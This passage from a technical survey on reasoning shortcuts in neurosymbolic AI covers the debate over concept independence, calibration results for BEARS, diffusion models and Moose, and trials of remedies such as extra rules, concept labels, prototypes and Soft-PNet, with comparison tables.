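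van Krieken and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Take a set of readings that all fit the labels and, for each true concept vector, collect the outputs these readings would give. An independent network can spread its belief over all the readings only if each collection has a particular form: some concepts have fixed values, and the others take every possible combination of values. To express every possible weighting of the readings, the network needs more. Each collection must then contain a single vector, or two vectors that differ in exactly one concept.

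To see what this condition requires in the dashcam task, suppose the labels are consistent with only two interpretations, the correct one and one that classifies every pedestrian as a red light.

| In the frame | Outputs that remain possible | Can independent concepts express this? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | yes |
| red light only | red light | yes |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian, or red light | no |
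| both | both, or red light | yes |

In the last row, the network's prediction can be certain for the red light and uncertain for the pedestrian. In the third row, it would have to be uncertain for both concepts while assigning no probability to "neither". If the network gives each concept a probability of 50%, it also gives "neither" a probability of 25%, so the rule gives "go" a probability of 25%.

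The proof allows the network to learn any probabilities whatsoever for the separate concepts, so making the network larger would not help.

### The dispute over independence

In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues argued that assuming independence pushes models towards unjustified certainty. Their examples included a traffic light whose red and green lamps must never be on together. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, objected that the experiment used only permitted combinations of lamps. A network can satisfy the rule on all of these by reading every lamp as off.

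Faronius and Dos Martires repeated the test with handwritten digits as lamps, where 1 meant "on". When trained only on permitted pairs, the independent model did classify every lamp as off. When they added forbidden pairs, it learned to classify the digits almost perfectly. They also tried a network that assigned probabilities directly to the four combinations, so it could in principle represent any uncertainty about them. It put most of its probability on one permitted combination, whichever permitted pair it was shown.

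That result follows from the gradient. Suppose two combinations are acceptable, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. Training raises the score of the first twice as strongly as that of the second, so a small random lead grows until one combination dominates, even if the model is able to express doubt between them.

In July 2025, van Krieken and colleagues replied with the theorem and pointed out that the corrected traffic-light task contains no shortcuts. A forbidden pair has both lamps on (two 1s), so the network must read each 1 correctly. It must then also read the 0 correctly to handle a permitted pair of 0 and 1. The experiment therefore could not test whether independence hides shortcuts.

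They compared several networks on both tasks, using the usual objective and one that rewards spreading probability evenly over all combinations that fit the label. The table shows concept accuracy, followed by *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. All the models shown had label accuracy above 99%.

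| Network | Objective | Traffic lights, no shortcut | XOR, one shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent digits | usual | 99.9% / 0.2% | 45.0% / 55.0% |
| four combinations | usual | 69.3% / 29.7% | 53.6% / 45.0% |
| four combinations | even spread | 75.7% / 0.8% | 45.6% / 6.6% |
| second digit depends on first | usual | 99.9% / 0.1% | 45.0% / 55.0% |
| second digit depends on first | even spread | 88.8% / 15.0% | 51.0% / 10.2% |

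On XOR, each run of the independent model got nearly every digit right or nearly every digit wrong, always with high confidence. Letting the second digit depend on the first made no difference under the usual objective. The calibration error dropped only when the researchers also changed the objective.

On the traffic-light task, that objective trains the network to believe equally in all three permitted combinations, even though the data as a whole are enough to determine which one the picture shows. A network that followed it exactly would read both lamps as off in every permitted picture, with a confidence of two thirds. It would get about 75% of the lamps right, and the four-combination network scored 75.7%. Such a network is well calibrated but fails to learn something the labels could have taught it.

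Faronius and Dos Martires also argued that languages such as DeepProbLog can express dependent concepts by building them from independent choices. For XOR, a program could add one hidden coin flip and let heads mean (1, 0) and tails mean (0, 1). Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but note that standard benchmarks come with fixed programs without such additions.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (November 2026) takes a similar position. It calls independence a modelling choice and treats the shortcut results as relevant only to models that make that choice. The theorem therefore holds for networks with independent concepts and fixed rules, but it does not limit neurosymbolic AI as a whole. On a task without shortcuts, the independent model did as well as any in the table. How to train a more expressive model so that it is uncertain only about what the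 labels leave undetermined is still an open question.

### Diffusion models and Moose

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one attempt to model dependence between concepts. A masked diffusion model starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, each based on the concepts already filled in. For an XOR image with the label 1, it could pick 0 or 1 for the first digit with equal probability and then the opposite value for the second, so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability one half. If the model filled in both digits in the same step, it would treat them as independent again. Van Krieken and colleagues report significant improvements on the rsbench tasks over models that treat concepts as independent.

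In August, Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (*Moose*, 2026) tested both this approach and BEARS on a new kind of rule set. Their system, Moose, compiles an ontology into a circuit for computing probabilities. An ontology is a structured vocabulary, like those biologists and doctors use to classify genes and diseases. Moose itself treats concepts as independent. BEARS and the diffusion model are optional additions that replace its concept probabilities.

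Three tasks used handwritten digits. The training labels gave facts such as "even" or "prime" about one digit, about a digit and its successor, or about a digit and the one two places higher. The other three tasks used computer-generated pictures of pizzas:

- In the first, training revealed the kind of pizza but not its toppings, and the test used five new kinds.
- In the second, training revealed one property, such as "not vegetarian", which could leave three kinds of pizza possible.
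- In the third, the label "spicy" did not show which of four spicy toppings were present.

The table shows concept accuracy and calibration error, averaged over five runs. The researchers computed the gradient from samples for one diffusion column and exactly for the other.

| Task | Moose alone | With BEARS | With diffusion, sampled | With diffusion, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one digit | 48.1% / 10.6% | 50.1% / 3.9% | 46.6% / 6.0% | 49.4% / 5.1% |
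| digit and successor | 74.6% / 4.9% | 76.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 7.3% | 62.6% / 7.4% |
| digit and digit two higher | 96.1% / 1.1% | 89.2% / 5.6% | 62.7% / 4.6% | 60.1% / 7.9% |
| new kinds of pizza | 68.1% / 30.8% | 68.6% / 28.2% | 72.2% / 7.5% | 67.4% / 30.8% |
| one property of the pizza | 84.5% / 15.5% | 87.9% / 12.3% | 78.5% / 2.6% | 84.7% / 15.3% |
| spicy toppings | 81.0% / 15.3% | 84.2% / 11.3% | 63.9% / 8.9% | 80.1% / 6.9% |

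On the last two tasks, where the labels leave the concepts ambiguous, BEARS improved both accuracy and calibration. Mashkova and colleagues confirmed the accuracy gains over 20 runs. The diffusion model had the lowest calibration errors on these tasks, but the version with sampled gradients lost a good deal of accuracy. On the third digit task, where Moose alone almost always found the right digit, both additions made it less accurate and worse calibrated. The new objective had a similar effect on the traffic lights.

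The choice of gradient sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. On new kinds of pizza, the diffusion model's calibration error was 7.5% with sampled gradients and 30.8% with exact ones, the same as for Moose alone. The digit tasks used at most two images at a time, and compiling the circuit took about 40 times as long with four.

A low calibration error does not prove that a model is aware of its shortcuts. On the second digit task, Logic Tensor Networks got only 14.5% of the digits right, with a calibration error of 10.0%. A model that gave every digit a probability of 10% would be almost perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the digits apart. A shortcut-aware model must have low confidence in the ambiguous concepts and high confidence in the others, so the two groups need separate scores. Computing those scores requires concept labels, even if the model trained without any.

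### What agreement between models does not prove

When several models agree on a concept, they may all have made the same mistake. In MNIST-AddMul, two ways of reading the digits fit the sums, and models trained with the Semantic Loss learned the wrong one in essentially every run. Comparing those runs would have shown near-complete agreement on digits that were all wrong. Repeating ordinary training reveals an ambiguity only if different runs learn different readings.

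The diversity term in BEARS addresses this directly by rewarding a network for finding the other reading, but training may still fail to find it. The ensemble's members also share their rules and training images, so a faulty rule or a spurious feature can cause the same error in all of them.

Uncertainty-guided labelling has the same limitation. An ensemble can supply the candidate readings that Takemura and colleagues' rule needs, and a developer can use disagreements between the models to choose which concept to label next. But this method never selects concepts on which every model agrees. The developer should therefore keep part of the labelling budget for random images of those concepts, where a few labels are enough to expose a consistent misreading.

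## Trials of remedies

To remove a reasoning shortcut, a developer has to ensure that the wrong reading of the concepts is penalized in training. The rules, the training objective and the network's design all affect which wrong readings fit the labels, so a remedy can change any of them. BEARS and the diffusion models reveal an ambiguity but don't remove it.

### Stricter rules

The easiest change is to add a rule. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding one to the dashcam model which says that a red light and a green light cannot both be present. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears with a green light, provided the training data contain such frames.

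This rule is not enough in the simplified dashcam task, because the decision to stop or go doesn't depend on green lights. A network can keep classifying pedestrians as red lights, never output "green light", and satisfy the new rule vacuously. The rule helps only if something else, such as a few labelled green lights, keeps the green-light concept correct. The overview lists no experiment with added rules on any task. According to the overview, rules can't be added to arithmetic tasks because an extra rule would change what addition means.

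Changing the arithmetic behind the rules, as matrix-based logic programming does, can steer training but excludes no wrong reading.

Takemura and colleagues automated the search for extra constraints with a greedy repair algorithm. It uses a solver to find a shortcut, picks a symbol that the shortcut gets wrong, adds a constraint that fixes the symbol to its true value, and repeats until the solver finds no more shortcuts. On MNIST-Half, for example, the solver might return the shortcut that maps 2 to 3. Constraining 2 to its true value eliminates both this shortcut and the other one, which maps 2 to 4. Each round removes at least one shortcut, but the algorithm doesn't always find the smallest set of constraints. Finding the smallest such set from a list of candidates is NP-hard.

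They compared this algorithm with one that adds constraints at random.

| Task | Symbols | Constraints added, greedy | Constraints added, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kand-Logic (reduced) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1 (succeeded in 80% of runs) |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
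| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |

On the digit tasks, one or two constraints were enough. On Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, the algorithm had to fix every symbol, so the few invented examples used in place of the data did not affect the result. The greedy method's failure on CLE4EVR is as puzzling as its failure on SDD-OIA, because fixing one of eight symbols per round should take at most eight rounds.

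A programmer also cannot write a constraint such as "a 2 must count as a 2" into the program as a rule. The constraint refers to what the image shows, so a network can learn it only from images that someone has labelled as 2s. The algorithm is best understood as a way of deciding which concepts to label. Takemura and colleagues did not train any models on the repaired tasks.

### Several tasks with the same concepts

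Training on several tasks at once also makes the rules stricter, because the network's single set of concepts must give the right answer under the rules of every task. The choice of the second task matters a great deal, as the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 show.

| What the labels give for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
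| sum and product | 4 |
| all three | 1 |

Given only the sum and the comparison, a network can still read 4 + 5 as 3 + 6 and 3 + 2 as 4 + 1. The sum and product together identify the two digits but not their order, which the comparison provides.

Marconato and colleagues ran the main trial of this method, the AddMul experiment, in which training on sums and products together gave almost perfect digit scores. The overview lists no trial on shapes or driving images.

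In the dashcam example, a useful second task would be one in which pedestrians and red lights have different effects, such as predicting ambulance drivers' decisions in emergencies. The model could then train on both tasks with all four combinations of pedestrian and red light.

| In the frame | Ordinary decision | Emergency decision |
|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go |
| red light only | stop | go |
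| pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| both | stop | stop |

Only the last two rows have the same pair of labels, so the number of maps that fit falls from 27 to 4. All four maps get "pedestrian" right, and they differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present. Marking the pedestrians by hand in every frame would leave the same four maps. The second task requires a second set of labels, and it isn't always obvious which task would separate the concepts that matter.

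### How many concept labels a model needs

Concept supervision adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong concepts on the images somebody has labelled. How far these labels reach depends on the network. If the network can learn any map, labelling one combination of concepts says nothing about the others. For this case, Marconato and colleagues derived the number of maps that still fit. If n_y concept vectors lead to label y and ν_y of them have concept labels, the number is the product over all labels of

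n_y^(n_y − ν_y)

or, with a reconstruction term that works perfectly, the product of (n_y − ν_y)!. The parity of three bits has two labels with four vectors each.

| Labelled vectors, out of 8 | Maps that fit | Maps that fit, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 (one per label) | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 (two per label) | 256 | 4 |
| 6 (three per label) | 16 | 1 |
| 8 (all) | 1 | 1 |

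Without reconstruction, only complete labelling removes every shortcut. That is impractical for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, which have about 2.1 million combinations, far more than there are training images.

If the network reads each digit separately, a labelled 4 helps wherever a 4 appears. In theory, labels for the 4 and the 9 determine every digit in the task with even and odd digits, but a trial with exactly these labels shows that they may not be enough in practice. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared the labels with two other remedies, a reconstruction term and an entropy term that rewards using all the digits. The table gives average F1 scores for the digits.

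| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| reconstruction and entropy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| reconstruction and labels | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| all three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

With the labels alone, DeepProbLog did not learn the two labelled digits. A network that recognised every 4 and every 9 would score at least 0.07 overall, even if it read all the other digits as 4s or 9s. Training on the sums apparently taught the network a wrong reading that used three digits. The concept labels ruled this reading out but were apparently too weak to correct it. The entropy term, which penalises such readings, made the labels effective for two of the three models.

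How much the same labels help can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the objective. When labels are scarce, the overview recommends using them for concepts that the model must tell apart in later tasks, such as pedestrians and red lights, rather than for distinctions that no decision depends on.

### Reconstruction, entropy, contrastive and smoothing terms

Several remedies need no concept labels. One is a *reconstruction term*, which requires a second network, the decoder, to redraw the image from the concepts. This rules out collapse but not swaps. In the task with even and odd digits, perfect reconstruction would leave only one shortcut, the swap between digits five places apart.

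The trial fell far short of that. With reconstruction alone, all three models still used only three of the ten digits. Either the penalty was too weak, or the decoder received information about the digits by some other route. Reconstruction can therefore fail on digit addition, where the overview lists it as effective. The method is impractical for street scenes because redrawing a pedestrian first requires separating the person from the background. The decoder also makes the model larger and harder to train.

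An *entropy term* is much cheaper. It averages the network's concept probabilities over a batch of images and rewards an even spread:

H = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c)

where p̄(c) is the average probability of concept value c. A network that uses three digits equally often scores 1.10, and one that uses all ten scores 2.30. The term discourages collapse but doesn't reveal which symbol belongs to which digit, so a swap can score as well as the correct reading. The overview reports that it did not prevent shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

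*Contrastive learning* also works against collapse and is easier to train than a decoder. It matches the concepts of altered copies of an image and pushes them away from the concepts of other images in the batch. The alterations have to preserve the image's meaning, so a 6 can't be turned upside down, because it would become a 9. In a large batch of digits, the method also pushes apart many pairs of images that show the same digit. There is no proof that it reduces the number of shortcuts, and the overview lists no trial of it with fixed rules.

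*Smoothing* limits how confident the network can be in any concept. In theory this caps the shortcut risk that Yang and colleagues defined, because the true concept always keeps some probability. But the most probable concept can still be wrong, for example if the network assigns a pedestrian a 90% probability of being a red light instead of 100%. A network that spreads its probability over two concept vectors leading to the same label is also smooth but still uses a shortcut. Yang and colleagues found that smoothing improved abductive learning on digits, mainly when the sums ruled out many pairs.

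Combining these terms takes care. Smoothing conflicts with concept labels and reconstruction, which both require definite concepts. Each added term also has a weight to tune, and tuning it well requires measuring concept quality, which again requires concept labels. Several of these remedies are much less effective when the rules are learned.

### Choosing among possible explanations

Abductive learning trains the network on one of the explanations that fit the label, so the result depends on how it picks one. If the network reads 4 + 5 as 4 + 4 and the label is 9, changing a single digit to match the label gives either 4 + 5 or 5 + 4, and both fit the rules equally well.

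Yang and colleagues compared four ways of picking on six digit-addition datasets they built and on BDD-OIA, a set of driving images. The addition datasets had 30,000 examples each and ranged from sums that rule out many digit pairs to sums that rule out few. The table gives accuracy for the digits on the easiest and hardest of these, then for the concepts and actions in BDD-OIA.

| Method | Digits, easiest | Digits, hardest | Driving concepts | Driving actions |
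|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, for comparison | 22.9% | 2.8% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| any explanation, at random | 82.2% | 31.6% | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| fewest changed symbols | 80.6% | 19.5% | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| most probable under the current network | 89.6% | 4.0% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| most probable under a pretrained network | 98.6% | 98.6% | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Using the current network to choose an explanation works well when the sums allow few explanations and very badly when they allow many. If the network has started to misread a digit, it will choose an explanation that contains the same mistake, and training on that explanation will make it more confident in the mistake. Choosing at random does better on the hardest dataset because it doesn't reinforce the network's errors, although its results varied widely between runs.

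The pretrained network almost solves the digit tasks, and its score hardly changes with the difficulty of the sums. This suggests that it learned the digits from pretraining and not from the sums. Pretraining is in effect a form of concept supervision, and using it requires first obtaining a network that already recognises the concepts.

The driving figures look better than those from other trials, but they are plain accuracies averaged over 21 yes-or-no concepts. If most concepts are absent from most frames, a network that always answers "no" would also score well. The random and fewest-changes versions scored almost the same in every run, with standard deviations below 0.1 points, which is consistent with always answering "no" but doesn't prove it. F1 scores would help settle this, but Yang and colleagues report none for BDD-OIA. The overview lists abductive learning among the methods that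 do not prevent shortcuts on this dataset.

### Reading each object separately

The most effective remedy that needs no labels is to have the network process each object separately, so that it can't mix up the properties of different objects. On digit addition with all pairs in the training set, this removed every shortcut, both in theory and in the trained models. It also speeds up learning, because everything the network learns about a digit in the first position applies to the second.

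Having the network examine each object separately doesn't help when the separate readings are ambiguous, as with the even and odd digits. The overview reports that it was also insufficient on Kandinsky patterns, the coloured shapes used in Kand-Logic. A network that examines one coloured shape at a time can still confuse red with blue if the rule treats the colours alike, and one that examines a cropped picture of a pedestrian can still call it a red light.

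Second, the objects must be located. The positions of digits in a pair are known in advance, but a street scene requires hand-drawn boxes or a separate object detector, and the rules cannot be applied to any object the detector misses.

### A few labelled examples as prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia designed their own remedy for the case in which a developer can afford only a handful of concept labels. Their network doesn't output concepts directly. It turns each image into a vector z, called an embedding, and compares it with a *prototype* for each concept. The prototype m_c is the average of the embeddings of the labelled examples of concept c. The probability of a concept falls with the squared distance to its prototype:

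p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "pedestrian" and 3 from the one for "no pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is 88%. The rule layer uses these probabilities as usual. Training aims both to classify held-back labelled examples by their nearest prototype and to get the right labels on all other images through the rules. The method keeps a separate set of prototypes for each group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as the colours.

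Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute its success to the gradient. When a prediction breaks a rule, the correction to z gives more weight to prototypes close to the image. But an ordinary output layer has the same property. Expanding the squared distance shows that, apart from a term that cancels, the score of concept c is 2m_c · z − ‖m_c‖², as in a standard linear layer. The main difference is that the labelled images determine the weights here, whereas training can adjust a standard layer's weights freely until any reading fits the labels.

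Given one labelled example of every concept, the method is guaranteed to rule out all incorrect assignments of concepts to images. Besides the usual assumptions about the data, the guarantee requires all images of the same concept to lie closest to the same prototype, even if it is the wrong one. One labelled example of a concept then has the same effect as labelling every image of it. If the network placed images of 3 closest to the prototype for 5, it would misclassify the labelled 3 too, and training would correct the error for all 3s together.

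The method's success depends largely on the clustering assumption. A network that already groups all the 3s together has solved most of the perception problem and only has to learn which digit each group represents. However, the method does not force an expressive network to form such groups, and the network could still place the labelled 3 apart from most other 3s.

In the trials, the models had one labelled image per digit, nine labelled examples for Kand-Logic, and 126 fully annotated frames for BDD-OIA. The researchers also pretrained ordinary networks on the same labelled images, with over 150 altered copies for the digits and shapes. The table shows F1 scores for the concepts.

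| Task and model | No concept labels | Labels used for pretraining | Labels used as prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Even and odd digits, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Even and odd digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
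| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the digits, ten labelled images were enough to learn almost perfect concepts with prototypes, while pretraining on the same images worked far less well. On Kand-Logic, almost all of the improvement came from having labelled examples rather than from the choice of method. Each shape and colour varies so little between pictures that either method can learn it from a few examples.

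The result on BDD-OIA is much weaker than the paper's summary of it. The score of 0.16 is twice the baseline but still very low, and the standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15 are larger than the improvement. Concept collapse improved more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used many more combinations of concepts but did not get most of them right. One reason for the low score may be that two frames with the same concept, such as "clear road", can look completely different, which would violate the clustering assumption.

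Another test on BDD-OIA supports the method more strongly. An ordinary DeepProbLog model given the same 126 annotated frames lost concept accuracy as the researchers added more images labelled only with actions. The action labels gradually outweighed the concept labels. The concept accuracy of the model with prototypes stayed roughly stable.

The method also works less well when some concepts have no labelled example. It places the prototype for each of these near the average of the known ones, with some random noise. On Kand-Logic, leaving one concept unlabelled lowered the scores from 0.90–0.94 to 0.64–0.73, and leaving two unlabelled lowered them to 0.41–0.55. That is still better than having no labels, but it is safer to have at least one labelled example of every important concept.

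### Soft grounding with prototypes

The rule part of the objective must have a derivative, and for complex tasks it can be laborious to write and slow to compute. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, September 2026) removes it. The paper's method, Soft-PNet, first uses a solver or generator to store a large collection of valid solutions. For each training example, it keeps several that fit the label and weights them by how well they match the prototypes. A random search occasionally proposes swapping one solution for another with the same label, and is more likely to accept the swap if the new solution matches the prototypes better.

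Suppose a pair of digits has the sum 10, and the prototypes give the solution (4, 6) a probability of 0.3 and (2, 8) a probability of 0.1. The weights are then 75% and 25%, so the network is trained to give the first digit a 75% probability of being 4 and a 25% probability of being 2. As the prototypes improve, the weights become more one-sided. The method resembles abductive learning, except that it keeps several explanations and uses labelled examples to judge them.

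The comparison included the earlier prototype method with the Semantic Loss, and soft grounding without prototypes. Soft grounding is a 2023 method that searches the solutions using only the network's own predictions. The table shows concept accuracy, then label accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Even and odd digits | 4-by-4 Sudoku | Kand-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| soft grounding without prototypes | 27.3% / 5.1% | 31.8% / 75.8% | not applicable |
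| prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.4% / 73.8% | 98.8% / 91.2% | 91.5% / 83.8% |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4% / 93.0% | 98.6% / 89.8% | 90.3% / 81.6% |

In the digit task, the test pairs combined an even digit with an odd one, which never happened in training, so the label scores measure whether a model can reuse what it learned about each digit in new combinations. Shortcuts prevent this kind of reuse. In the Sudoku task, the label is whether a board is valid, and swapping digits throughout a board never changes that. The four digits can be matched to the four symbols in 24 ways that all fit the labels, so no number of boards could teach a model which symbol is a 3. One labelled image of each digit resolves this.

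The table also contains a partial replication of the earlier prototype method. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% digit accuracy with the Semantic Loss, with very little variation. In the replication, the same combination reached 85.4%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that learned shortcuts. The two setups may differ in details, but the method's guarantee holds only if the images cluster properly, so it would fail in this way in runs where they do not.

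An ablation on Sudoku tested the parts of Soft-PNet separately. Keeping only one candidate solution lowered digit accuracy from 98.6% to 73.0%. Removing the random search barely changed digit accuracy (98.5%). Removing the prototypes from the scoring lowered the F1 score for boards from 88.5% to 32.0%, while digit accuracy stayed at 90.0%. Since the boards don't determine which digit is which, the labelled images must still have influenced that version through another part of its training.

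Soft-PNet also cut training time by about half on Sudoku and by 14% on the digits. It saves less design work than the description suggests, because someone still has to supply a generator of valid solutions and a way of moving between them for each task. If the stored solutions miss the true one, the network can't learn it from that example. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA, where the earlier method was weakest, to future work.

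### Concept labels from vision-language models

Large pretrained models that handle both images and text could supply the concept labels. A developer can ask such a model whether a frame contains a pedestrian, and can repeat this for every frame and concept at low cost. Several concept bottleneck models already learn from such labels. They would help most with data like BDD-OIA, which has thousands of images and 21 concepts for each. They are less necessary for ten digits, because a person can label the prototypes in a minute.

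Marconato and colleagues warn that errors in the labels can add substantial noise. They cite 2025 work in which these models mispredicted even basic concepts, but they give no error rates. Two other 2025 results fit this warning. In one, o3 often misread or miscopied puzzle grids given as pictures. In the other, prompted models named plants from their leaves less accurately than a trained network did, but the comparison covers only final answers, so it doesn't show which system had the better concepts.

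How much labeling errors matter depends on how the labels are used. If a model labels each of 21 concepts correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, only 34% of frames get a completely correct set. A network trained directly on those labels would learn from many wrong combinations. Less accurate labels are enough to choose between two complete readings. For example, if a network has either learned "pedestrian" and "red light" correctly or swapped them, labels that are only 80% accurate are enough to tell which. If the errors are again independent, a majority over 25 relevant frames would give the wrong answer less than once in a thousand times.

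That calculation fails if the errors are systematic. A model that misses people in the dark will miss them in every dark frame, so more labels from it will repeat the mistake. The model may also rely on the same brake lights as the network it is supposed to correct.

Stronger models have replaced those used for the 2025 results, so the 2025 error rates are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Better models should make fewer random errors, but neither the overview nor the trials of prototypes report how accurately a current model labels the concepts in BDD-OIA. A developer can find out by comparing the model's labels with a few hundred hand-marked frames, chosen to include rare and difficult ones. The frames would have to be marked carefully because the dataset's own annotations are unreliable.

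### Results by type of task

The following table covers models with fixed rules. The numbers are concept F1 scores. "Not tested" means neither the trials described here nor the overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a result. Marconato and colleagues also claim that prototypes succeed on CLEVR scenes, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia did not test prototypes on CLEVR, so the prototype entry for shapes is based only on Kand-Logic.

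| Remedy | Digits | Shapes and objects | Driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rules | not possible for plain arithmetic | not tested | not tested |
| Several tasks at once | worked with sum and product | not tested | not tested |
| Concept labels | worked, but labels for only two digits failed without an entropy term | worked | improved the concepts, many errors left |
| Reconstruction | failed on even and odd digits | not tested | not tested |
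| Entropy | helped one of three models; two with added labels | not tested | did not prevent shortcuts |
| Contrastive learning | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Smoothing | helped abductive learning | not tested | not tested |
| Abductive pseudo-labels | reliable only with a pretrained network | not tested | improved accuracy, shortcuts not excluded |
| Separate reading of objects | worked if training covered all pairs | not sufficient | not tested alone |
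| Prototypes | 0.95 to 0.98; 0.83 in a later trial | 0.90 to 0.94; 0.82 in a later trial | 0.16 |
| Soft-PNet | 0.96 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Labels from vision-language models | not tested | not tested | not tested |
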